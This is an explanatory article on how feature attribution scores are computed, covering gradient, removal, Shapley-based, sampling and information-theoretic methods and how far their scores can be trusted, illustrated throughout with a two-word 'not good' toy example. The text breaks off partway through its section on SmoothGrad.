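# Feature attribution by sampling and by information theory: how the scores are computed and how far they can be trusted

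## What it means to credit a decision to parts of the input

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single decision of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained model, an input and one of the model's outputs for that input, and gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to that output. The parts, called features, may be pixels or square patches in a photograph, words in a review, or short stretches of sound in a recording. The numbers are called attribution scores, and software usually shows them as a heat map over the input. Some methods compute the scores from the network's gradients. Others run the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and average the results, or measure in bits how much information each part provides about the decision.

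A doctor may use attribution to check whether a diagnosis rests on the lesion or on something else in the picture, and an engineer may use it to look for the cue that misled a classifier. Lenders in the United States must by law tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), researchers have proposed using explanation methods to generate these notices when a black-box model makes the decision.

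Here f is the model and x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is an input with n features. The explanation is a list of n numbers, one for each feature, usually positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. Since f has to return a single number, someone must first choose which output to explain, such as the probability of one class or the raw score from which the network computes that probability. These two choices can lead to different explanations of the same decision.

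### A two-word example

Suppose a model reads two-word reviews and returns the probability that the review is positive. To see how each word of "not good" affects that probability, one can replace words with a neutral stand-in and run the model again.

| Words the model sees | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 |
| only "not" | 0.40 |
| only "good" | 0.90 |
| both | 0.20 |

Together the two words move the output from 0.50 to 0.20, a change of −0.30. How much of that belongs to each word?

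The obvious way to score a word is to remove it and measure how the output changes, but the scores need not add up to the total change they are supposed to explain. Without "not" the model returns 0.90, so "not" gets 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70. Without "good" it returns 0.40, so "good" gets 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. These scores add up to −0.90, three times the actual change of −0.30.

The surplus comes from the interaction between the words. On its own "not" lowers the output by 0.10, and "good" on its own raises it by 0.40, so if the words acted independently the model would return 0.80 for the pair. It returns 0.20. The missing −0.60 belongs to the combination, and taking out either word destroys the combination, so one-at-a-time removal charges the whole −0.60 to both of them. (Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of adding the features, split the −0.60 instead of counting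 it twice.)

No other pair of numbers would fix this completely, because one number per feature cannot record how features act on each other. To match every removal, the scores would have to be −0.70 for "not" and −0.20 for "good" and also sum to −0.30, but those two scores sum to −0.90. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved more generally that the scores from one-at-a-time removal and four gradient-based methods match the effect of removing every possible subset of features only when the model behaves linearly.

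### Three things the number can mean

So far a score has meant the effect of removing a feature. It can also mean how much the output changes when the feature changes slightly, or how much information the feature gives about the output. These meanings are easy to confuse, but they can give the same feature different scores even in very simple models.

Ancona and colleagues distinguish the first two with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. An extra dollar in x₂ brings in almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in x₁, so x₂ matters more by sensitivity. Suppose the investor put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂. Removing x₁ lowers the final capital by $105,000, while removing x₂ lowers it by $10,000, so x₁ matters more by this measure. Sensitivity is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, but people usually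 want an explanation to show where the money came from, which the second measure does.

A part of the input can also be informative about a decision without affecting it. Suppose half the reviews in a collection contain "good", always followed by an exclamation mark, and the other half have no exclamation marks. The model checks only for "good" and answers "positive" exactly when it finds it. Deleting the exclamation mark doesn't change the answer, so its removal effect is zero. But the mark is fully informative, because anyone who knows whether a review has the mark also knows the model's answer.

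### Small changes: gradient maps and integrated gradients

The gradient map is the simplest attribution method for a neural network. For each feature, it takes the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as that feature's value changes, sometimes dropping the sign. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives, so the method takes very little compute. A word can't be increased slightly, so for text the program differentiates with respect to the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and combines the results into one figure. A gradient map can understate a feature's importance when the output has saturated. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, nearly its whole range, but the curve has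 flattened by x = 1, where its slope is only 0.034. A gradient map would therefore show the feature as almost irrelevant.

Integrated gradients repair this by collecting slopes along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a starting input x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and walk in a straight line from x′ to x:

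IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the saturated example the integral comes to 0.993, the full change, because by the fundamental theorem of calculus the scores of all features always add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property is called completeness. For "not good", the scores would have to add up to −0.30 if the walk started from the hidden words. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000, and they advise checking that the scores add up. Completeness fixes only the total, and how it is divided among the features depends on where the walk starts and which path it takes.

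### Removal, and what goes in the gap

A network with a fixed number of inputs needs a value for every input, so "removing" a feature means replacing it with something else, called the baseline. The baseline might be black or blur for a patch of an image, or an unknown-word token or a vector of zeros for a word. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods all simulate removal in some form. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they then measure, and how they summarize the measurements.

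The choice of baseline can change the scores. Sarpong and Commey take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), they give 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, for the same model and the same prediction. Both answers are correct, because the baseline (0, 0) compares the input with one where both features are zero, while (1, 0) compares it with one where x₁ is already 1. In an image, a black baseline makes xᵢ − x′ᵢ zero for any pixel that is already black, so that pixel scores zero however much the network relies on it.

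Removal can also produce an off-distribution input, which is one unlike those the model learned from, such as a photograph with a grey square pasted over the dog's head. The model still returns a number, but that number may be a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this worry about tests that scramble the top-scoring pixels, where the score may drop "simply because the network has never seen anything like it in training". The same worry applies to the "not good" table. If training included no half-hidden reviews, the 0.40 and the 0.90 are extrapolations, and the scores of −0.70 and −0.20 depend on them.

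The amount of computation is a more tractable problem. Two words have four combinations of shown and hidden, but twenty features have over a million, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact enumeration at about twenty features. Beyond that, methods use a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random samples that stands in for a sum or integral too large to compute. For "not good", we can flip a coin for each word to decide whether to show it, run the model, and repeat. The exact average over the four rows of the table is 0.50. A hundred random runs will typically miss it by about 0.025, and halving that error takes four times as many runs. More runs therefore reduce the noise that random sampling adds to the scores, but they don't fix a bad baseline.

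### Measuring information

The information-based methods use three quantities. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for outcomes with probabilities p it is H = −Σ p log p. With both words hidden, the model gives "positive" and "negative" probabilities of 0.50 each, so the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. With both words shown, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.80, and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so papers that use different units can report different numbers for the same quantity.

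Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one random quantity, X, lowers the entropy of another, Y, so I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X). In the collection of reviews above, the exclamation mark and the model's answer share 1 bit, because the two possible answers are equally likely until you see the mark, which then determines the answer. Two independent coin tosses share 0 bits.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another distribution Q: D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). If P is the model's answer with both words shown (0.20, 0.80) and Q is its answer with both hidden (0.50, 0.50), the divergence is 0.28 bits, or 0.19 nats. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and it is not symmetric; swapping P and Q gives 0.32 bits. A score in bits can show that a word mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered the probability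 of "positive". If the two words had raised that probability to 0.80 instead of lowering it to 0.20, the divergence would still be 0.28 bits, but the change in probability would be +0.30 instead of −0.30.

Covert and colleagues showed that removal-based methods can be interpreted in information-theoretic terms when the hidden features are replaced with values drawn from their distribution given the visible ones. This kind of removal can give credit even to the exclamation mark, which the model doesn't use. If "good" is hidden and the mark is visible, the mark implies that the missing word is "good", so the procedure fills it in and the model answers "positive". Whether this is desirable depends on which of the three meanings of credit the user has in mind.

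### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often conflated the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

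Whether an explanation helps people also doesn't show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

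Judging heat maps by eye has the same problem. Ancona and colleagues compared two maps for a network that had recognised a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients highlighted the empty middle of the digit, which looks like the right clue for a zero, and one-at-a-time removal did not. They then blanked out pixels in the order each map ranked them. The ranking from one-at-a-time removal changed the output more for about the first 20 pixels, and after that the ranking from integrated gradients changed it more. A viewer would have picked one map at a glance, but neither was better throughout the test.

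The score of −0.20 for "good" correctly describes this model's behavior, although it looks wrong because "good" is a positive word. When "not" is present, adding "good" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.40 to 0.20. A method that gave "good" a positive score might please more readers, but the score would be false as a description of what removing "good" does here.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They asked for a graded definition of when a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers one such definition, which requires that the scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and that the model's training covered interventions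 of that kind. The second requirement rules out evidence from inputs the model never learned to handle.

### Why there is no answer key

These questions cannot be settled by comparing the scores with true ones, because an ordinary network has no true scores to compare with. Human annotators cannot supply them, as Jacovi and Goldberg observed, because people who understood the model well enough to write down its reasons would not need the explanation. Annotators can mark the evidence a person would use, but the network may have used something else.

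Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the correct label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. An explanation should identify the features that influence the prediction, even when the model has learned something silly. They build artificial data from which they can remove a part without the artifacts that removal leaves in a natural photograph, and they record how far the output moves. This avoids much of the off-distribution problem, but it still requires choosing what a part's credit means. Their reference value for a part is the output with everything present minus the output with that part removed. Applied to "not good", this rule would give −0.70 and −0.20 as the true values, even though they involve double-counting.

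Even full access to the network does not determine how to divide the −0.60. An engineer can read every weight and run the model on any input, and the four rows of the table are a complete record of what the toy model does with these two words shown or hidden. But a feature's contribution has a value only after somebody has chosen a comparison, so it is not a quantity stored in the network that a better instrument could measure.

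Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, through proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Sundararajan and colleagues had already found in 2017 that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between the effects of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

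Shanklin and colleagues show that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In the toy model, a test that hides one word at a time gives a perfect mark to the scores −0.70 and −0.20. A test that hides both words together ranks any pair that adds up to −0.30 higher, including pairs that are badly wrong about each word alone. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete specification because it doesn't establish what the scores are meant to show about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that, or how to combine the results. They argue that whoever picks a test has to justify those choices by how the explanation will be used, such as what a rejected borrower needs to learn from the notice.

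## Scores from hiding random sets of features

One-at-a-time removal gave "good" a score of −0.20 because it removed the word only while "not" was present. When "not" is hidden, adding "good" raises the output by 0.40. Several widely used attribution methods account for both cases by hiding many different sets of features, running the model on each altered input and combining the outputs into one score per feature. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they also work on a model that a company offers only over the internet.

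The notation v(S) means the model's output when only the features in the set S are visible. In this notation, the table for "not good" is v(neither) = 0.50, v(not) = 0.40, v(good) = 0.90 and v(both) = 0.20.

### Shapley values: averaging over orders

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. If every feature starts hidden and the features are revealed one at a time, the output may change with each one. A feature's Shapley value is the average change when it is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

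Two words can be added in two orders. Adding "not" changes the output by −0.10 if it comes first and by −0.70 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.40. For "good" the changes are +0.40 and −0.20, which average to +0.10. The two values add up to −0.30, the actual change from v(neither) to v(both), because the steps in either order add up to that change. Each word's value is its effect when added alone plus half of the −0.60 that comes from their interaction.

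Removing one word at a time gives "good" a negative score, because "good" lowers the model's output when "not" is present. The Shapley value also counts the case where "not" is absent. In that case "good" raises the output by more than it lowers it when "not" is present, so its Shapley value is positive.

For n features the formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Part of the method's appeal is a theorem that no other scores satisfy a certain short list of fairness conditions.

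The formula needs 2ⁿ model outputs, so programs usually estimate the scores. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes averaging over a small sample of the orders as the obvious way to do this. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already introduced a sampler of this kind. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) says that it makes a separate estimate for each feature and replaces the values of hidden features with values from the training data. Each draw for feature i takes a random order, runs the model just before and just after i is added, and records the difference. Following one order from beginning to end needs fewer runs per observation, since n + 1 runs give one observation for every feature.

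Averages from small samples can be badly off. Each random order gives "good" a value of either +0.40 or −0.20. The average over ten random orders is negative about one time in six, while the average over a hundred is negative less than once in a thousand.

### KernelSHAP: the same values from a regression

Lundberg and Lee also showed how to get all the Shapley values at once by fitting a line. Let zᵢ be 1 if feature i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and approximate the model's output by φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ. The coefficients that minimize the weighted squared error over all sets S are exactly the Shapley values, provided that a set with |S| visible features gets the weight

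π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set. The fit must therefore match the model exactly at both ends, and *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes this as two constraints: φ₀ equals the output with everything hidden, and the coefficients plus φ₀ add up to the output with everything shown.

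For "not good", the constraints are φ₀ = 0.50 and φ(not) + φ(good) = −0.30. The two remaining sets have equal weight, so the regression minimizes (φ(not) + 0.10)² + (φ(good) − 0.40)². Without the second constraint, the coefficients would be −0.10 and +0.40, which add up to 0.30. That is 0.60 too much. Subtracting 0.30 from each coefficient corrects this with the smallest increase in squared error, and again gives −0.40 and +0.10.

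The weights favour nearly empty and nearly full sets. With ten features, a set of one feature gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. KernelSHAP, the practical algorithm, samples sets with probabilities proportional to these weights, runs the model on them and solves the regression on the sample. Each run helps estimate every score, whereas in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampler it helps estimate only one. Lundberg and Lee found that the regression needed fewer model runs for similar accuracy.

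### LIME: a line fitted nearby

KernelSHAP borrowed its regression from LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had introduced a year earlier. LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) goes through these steps:

1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or "superpixels", which are connected patches of similar pixels.
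2. Hide random sets of parts. The program first draws at random how many to keep and then which ones. It deletes hidden words and greys out hidden superpixels.
3. Run the model on each altered input.
4. Weight each result by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Choose at most K parts with a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, then fit a weighted line to those parts. The slopes are the scores.

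The kernel width σ can strongly affect the scores, as "not good" shows when the fit keeps both words and uses each row of the table once. If σ is so large that all four rows count equally, the slopes are −0.40 for "not" and +0.10 for "good", the same as the Shapley values. If D is the number of hidden words and σ is set so that hiding one word halves the weight, the rows have weights 1, ½, ½ and 1/16, and the slopes become −0.61 and −0.11. As σ shrinks further, they approach −0.70 and −0.20, the scores from one-at-a-time removal. So whether LIME's score for "good" is positive or negative in this review can depend on σ, which most readers of the explanation will never see.

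Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's weights are heuristic, and that scores computed with them generally differ from the Shapley values and need not add up to the change in the output. In the equal-weights fit above, the line predicts 0.35 for the full review, but the model returns 0.20. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a strongly curved model may have no faithful linear explanation even close to the input, and suggested showing users how well the line fits the sampled outputs. They also noted that the choice of features can limit an explanation. If a model calls photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, hiding patches can't reveal this, since every visible patch is still sepia.

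### RISE: the average output when a pixel is visible

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, designed for images, does without the regression. The score of a pixel is the model's average output over all random masks that leave the pixel visible:

score(λ) = E[ f(masked image) | pixel λ visible ]

Suppose a separate coin flip decides whether to show each word of "not good". When "not" is visible, the output is 0.40 or 0.20, so its score is the average, 0.30. When "good" is visible, the output is 0.90 or 0.20, so its score is 0.55. Both scores include the overall average output of 0.50, and subtracting it leaves −0.20 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". These are half the Shapley values because the method compares "visible" with the overall average instead of with "hidden". The two methods otherwise agree here because, with two words, they weight the same comparisons equally.

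With more features, Shapley values and coin-flip scores use different weights. For three features, the Shapley formula gives weights of ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓ to the four possible sets of other features already present when a feature is added, while coin flips give each set ¼. For 49 image patches, coin flips nearly always leave between 14 and 35 patches visible. RISE therefore measures how the model handles photographs with about half their area hidden, and it almost never tests the nearly complete photographs that KernelSHAP weights heavily.

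Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask by flipping a coin to hide or keep each cell of a 7 × 7 grid, enlarging the grid smoothly to 256 × 256 and cutting out a 224 × 224 window at a random position. They avoid hiding pixels independently because scattered changes to single pixels can disrupt a network's output, and because a 224 × 224 image has 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ such masks. The smooth enlargement blurs the mask's edges, which avoids sharp outlines, and the random shifts let the final map vary more finely than the grid. The enlargement also creates intermediate values that dim a pixel without blacking it out, so, as Covert and colleagues point out, one has to ignore this step for the score to equal the average output with the pixel visible.

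The program multiplies each mask by the model's output for that mask, adds up the results and divides each pixel's total by the expected number of times the pixel is shown, rather than the actual number. If a patch happens to be shown in 51% of the runs instead of the expected 50%, its score is therefore about 2% too high, whatever the patch contains. Petsiuk and colleagues show several maps with background noise and attribute the noise partly to the limited number of masks.

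### Sobol and HSIC: how much the output varies with a patch

The next two methods treat the masks and the output as random quantities and measure how strongly the two are related. Sobol indices come from engineering and physics, where they divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) applied them to image patches.

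Under coin-flip masks, the output for "not good" has a variance of 0.065. The visibility of "not" alone accounts for 0.040 of this (62%), that of "good" alone for 0.0025 (4%), and their interaction for the remaining 0.0225 (35%). A feature's first-order Sobol index is the share it accounts for alone. Its total index adds the shares of all interactions that include it, so "not" has a total of 0.96 and "good" 0.38. These totals add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. When a feature's total index is much larger than its first-order index, as for "good", the feature acts mostly together with others.

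To estimate the total index of patch i, the program draws a random mask, redraws only the part that covers the patch, and measures the change in the output. The index is half the average squared change, divided by the variance of the output. Fel and colleagues fade patches by varying degrees instead of switching them on and off. They also reduce the sampling error by using evenly spread sequences of masks instead of purely random ones.

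A share of variance doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output. To add a sign, Fel and colleagues propose a variant that multiplies the total index by the sign of the feature's score from one-at-a-time removal. In the toy example, this would give "good" a score of −0.38, while its Shapley value is +0.10.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) replaced variance with a more general measure of statistical dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). With coin-flip masks and the paper's choice of settings, the method compares random runs in pairs and rates the similarity of their outputs on a bell-shaped curve. The score for patch i is a quarter of the difference between the average similarity of pairs that agree on whether the patch is visible and the average for pairs that disagree. If the patch has no connection with the output,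 the averages are equal and the score is zero.

HSIC can detect effects that a first-order Sobol index mostly misses. Showing "good" raises the average output only from 0.45 to 0.55, but it moves the possible outputs much further apart, from 0.40 and 0.50 to 0.20 and 0.90. The first-order Sobol index of "good" is one sixteenth of that of "not". If HSIC uses a bell curve whose width is the median output, the score of "good" is more than a third of that of "not".

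The same calculation can score two patches jointly. Subtracting their separate scores from the joint score leaves the dependence that comes only from the pair. For a photograph of a puma, Novello and colleagues found that the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2. The most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2.

### How many runs, and how much noise

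Because the sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of model runs, these methods need a lot of them:

| Method | Model runs in the original experiments |
|---|---|
| LIME | 5,000 in the timing example |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000, depending on the network |
| Sobol | 3,936, for 121 patches |
| HSIC | 764 or 1,536, for 49 patches |

The Sobol figure is high because the method redraws each patch separately. With d patches and N starting masks, it takes N(d + 2) runs, here 32 × 123. HSIC uses the same runs for all patches. Novello and colleagues cite theory that p runs give HSIC an error of order 1/√p, while Sobol indices need p(d + 2) runs for an error of the same order. This comparison leaves out constant factors, but HSIC was also faster in their 2022 timings for one network on one graphics processor. An explanation took 8.4 seconds with RISE, 6.5 with LIME, 5.3 with Sobol,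 4.1 with KernelSHAP and between 1.0 and 1.7 with HSIC.

Fel and colleagues checked how quickly the maps settle by comparing them with maps the same method made from 10,000 runs. Between 1,000 and 7,000 runs, the rank correlation rose from 0.8 to 0.97 for Sobol and from 0.65 to 0.73 for RISE. So two RISE maps made with the recommended number of masks may rank the patches of the same photograph quite differently. The test compares each method only with itself, so a map that settles quickly can still describe the model poorly.

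LIME has proved less robust to sampling noise than Ribeiro and colleagues expected. They thought it would be fairly robust because it gives distant samples little weight. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that instability is the most common criticism of LIME in the literature, and that two runs can give conflicting results for some kernel widths.

Shapley estimates have the same problem. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes cases in which two runs of one estimator rank different features first, although the prediction is the same. It finds such disagreement across datasets, model types and sampling strategies, even for predictions the model makes with high confidence. Two lists of scores can be numerically close and still disagree about which feature comes first, and someone who receives only the top three reasons for a decision sees only the disagreement. The paper also tested replacing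 the background data with a few cluster centres as a remedy. Repeated runs then agreed better, but their scores could be far from those computed with the full data, so agreement between runs is weak evidence of accuracy.

It is sensible to repeat each explanation with different random seeds before interpreting a difference in scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) does this to test whether grouping numerical features into bins changes LIME and KernelSHAP scores, using the variation between seeds as a noise floor.

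### Better estimators

Since 2020 most progress on Shapley values has come from getting more information out of each run. One simple method is to pair every set with its complement, so that a run showing only "not" always comes with a run showing only "good". Practitioners knew that this helped a great deal, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved why in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Shapley values depend only on the differences v(S) − v(complement of S). For "not good", the difference between showing both words and showing neither is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, and the difference between showing only "not" and showing only "good" is 0.40 − 0.90 = −0.50. Half the sum of these differences is −0.40, the value for "not", and half of (−0.30) − (−0.50) is +0.10, the value for "good". Pairing cancels whatever v(S) and v(complement of S) have in common, which only adds noise in unpaired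 samples.

Which sets to run is a separate choice. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, draw each set according to its leverage score, a statistical measure of how much unique information a row contributes to a regression. For the Shapley regression, this means picking a size between 1 and n − 1, all equally likely, and then a random set of that size. KernelSHAP instead favors very small and very large sets. With 100 features, it draws sets of size 1 about 25 times as often as sets of size 50. Musco and Witter proved that a number of runs proportional to n log n is enough to bring the regression's squared error close to the best possible. In their tests, their method had about half the error of the KernelSHAP version in the standard SHAP software. The guarantee is less informative about the scores themselves when the model's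 output is far from a linear function of which features are hidden, because even the best linear fit is then poor.

Regression-adjusted sampling deals with the bad fit directly. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a simple function g to the sampled outputs, compute its Shapley values exactly and use random sampling only for the remainder:

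φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(g) + φᵢ(v − g)

The sampling noise then depends on the remainder, which may be much smaller than the outputs. For "not good", the line 0.65 − 0.40·z(not) + 0.10·z(good) is off by only 0.15 on each of the four outputs. The function g can also be a collection of decision trees, which can represent interactions, as long as its Shapley values are quick to compute. With trees, the average error across eight datasets was up to 11 times lower than with sampled orders, 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than with leverage-score sampling. But the trees need enough samples to learn from, and KernelSHAP did better with few runs.

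Long texts need a different approach, because a 300-word review has far too many combinations of words for the methods above to capture its interactions one by one. Spectral methods rewrite the table of outputs as a sum of on-off patterns, with one coefficient for each set of features (a Fourier transform for sets). For "not good", the coefficients are 0.50 for the empty set, 0.20 for "not", −0.05 for "good" and −0.15 for the pair. Multiplying the two single-word coefficients by −2 gives the Shapley values, and the pair's coefficient records the interaction.

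*SPEX* (2025) adapts an algorithm from signal processing that finds the large coefficients without computing the rest, which works if only a few are large. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX scales to about a thousand features, but needs roughly 20,000 model runs to find combinations of up to five among 100 features. The paper also observes that in language models, important combinations usually contain smaller important ones. If three words matter jointly, pairs of them usually do too. Decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs on masked text and reads the coefficients off the trees. It matched the fit of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs.

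If the trees can't represent the model exactly, the scores may stay wrong however many times one runs the model, because the method doesn't correct for the difference between the trees and the model. Witter and colleagues report that ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP up to about five runs per feature, but less accurate with more runs.

Fumagalli and colleagues combined several of these ideas in OddSHAP, which uses trees to find promising combinations of features and then fits only the part of the output that affects Shapley values. They compared eleven estimators on eight tasks, with around 100 runs per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank at 1.5, followed by regression-adjusted sampling at 2.6, while sampled orders averaged 5.6. Regression-adjusted sampling had the lowest error on the two tasks with a transformer network, DistilBERT for text and a vision transformer for images.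 On DistilBERT, its squared error was one twentieth that of sampled orders.

These benchmarks need exact Shapley values for comparison, which are much easier to compute for decision trees than for neural networks. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computed them for neural networks on datasets where this had been infeasible. Leverage-score sampling again beat KernelSHAP, but the tree-based version of regression-adjusted sampling did well on some datasets and badly on others. Its advantage on tree models may therefore come partly from using trees itself.

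*ShapleyOG* (2026) observes that all the sampling rules above are fixed before the first output and can distinguish sets only by size. Its own estimator is adaptive, meaning it uses the outputs so far to choose which sets to run next.

### Three ways to fill the gap

All of these scores also depend on what the program puts in place of the hidden features. There are three common choices.

- **A fixed value.** RISE uses black, and LIME uses grey for superpixels. Each set costs one run.
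- **An independent draw from data.** The program takes the hidden values from other inputs, regardless of what is visible, and averages the outputs. KernelSHAP usually works this way. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, each explanation used 1,500 sampled sets and 40 background rows, which makes up to 60,000 altered inputs.
- **A conditional draw.** The program takes the hidden values only from inputs that match the visible ones, so that the filled-in input looks realistic. This requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other, which is hard to obtain for images or text.

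Lundberg and Lee defined their scores with the conditional draw, then assumed independent features to make the calculation practical. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two kinds of draw are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent.

A small example shows the difference. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁. The input to explain is (1, 1).

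| Fill | v(neither) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent draw | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional draw | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

The last row differs because of v(x₂). When only x₂ = 1 is visible, the conditional draw always sets x₁ to 1, so the model returns 1. As a result, x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it, as happened with the exclamation mark. This would mislead someone who wants to know whether a lending model uses an applicant's postcode.

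The independent draw avoids that mistake, but it feeds the model the input (1, 0), which never occurs in the data, and a model may behave differently on masked inputs than on real ones. For example, the model g = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) gives the same answer as f on every real input, because x₁ always equals x₂ in the data. The conditional draw gives both models the scores ¼ and ¼. The independent draw gives g the scores 5.5 and −5, which correctly describe its formula, including a term that has never affected a real prediction.

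## Scores from averaging gradients over random noise

Methods that hide features need only the model's outputs, but someone with access to the network can also use its gradients. The gradient at a single point is often too erratic to interpret, so several methods make many copies of the input, add random noise to each, and combine the gradients at those copies.

### Why gradients fluctuate

A model's output can stay close to a straight line while its gradient varies widely. The function f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(500x) stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, but its slope is 1 + 5·cos(500x), which oscillates between −4 and 6 with a period of about 0.013. Two inputs too similar for a person to tell apart can therefore get gradient scores with opposite signs.

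Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The output of such a network, before conversion to probabilities, is a surface of flat pieces that meet at creases. The gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at each crease, and a change to a photograph that is too small to see may cross many creases. According to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025), earlier measurements found that gradients get noisier as networks get deeper.

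It isn't clear that this noise is an error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the learned model or comes from the limits of the attribution method. In the sine example, the gradient correctly gives the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in x, but it is a poor predictor of the output when x changes by more than about a hundredth.

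### SmoothGrad, its square and VarGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Each εₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In the sine example, noise with σ = 0.01 shrinks the cosine term to almost nothing and leaves a slope of 1. With σ = 0.005, 4% of the cosine term remains, so the score lies between 0.78 and 1.22 depending on x.

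These figures assume infinitely many samples. With σ = 0.01, individual slopes in the example have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so an average over 50 copies is typically off by 0.5. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 5,000 copies.

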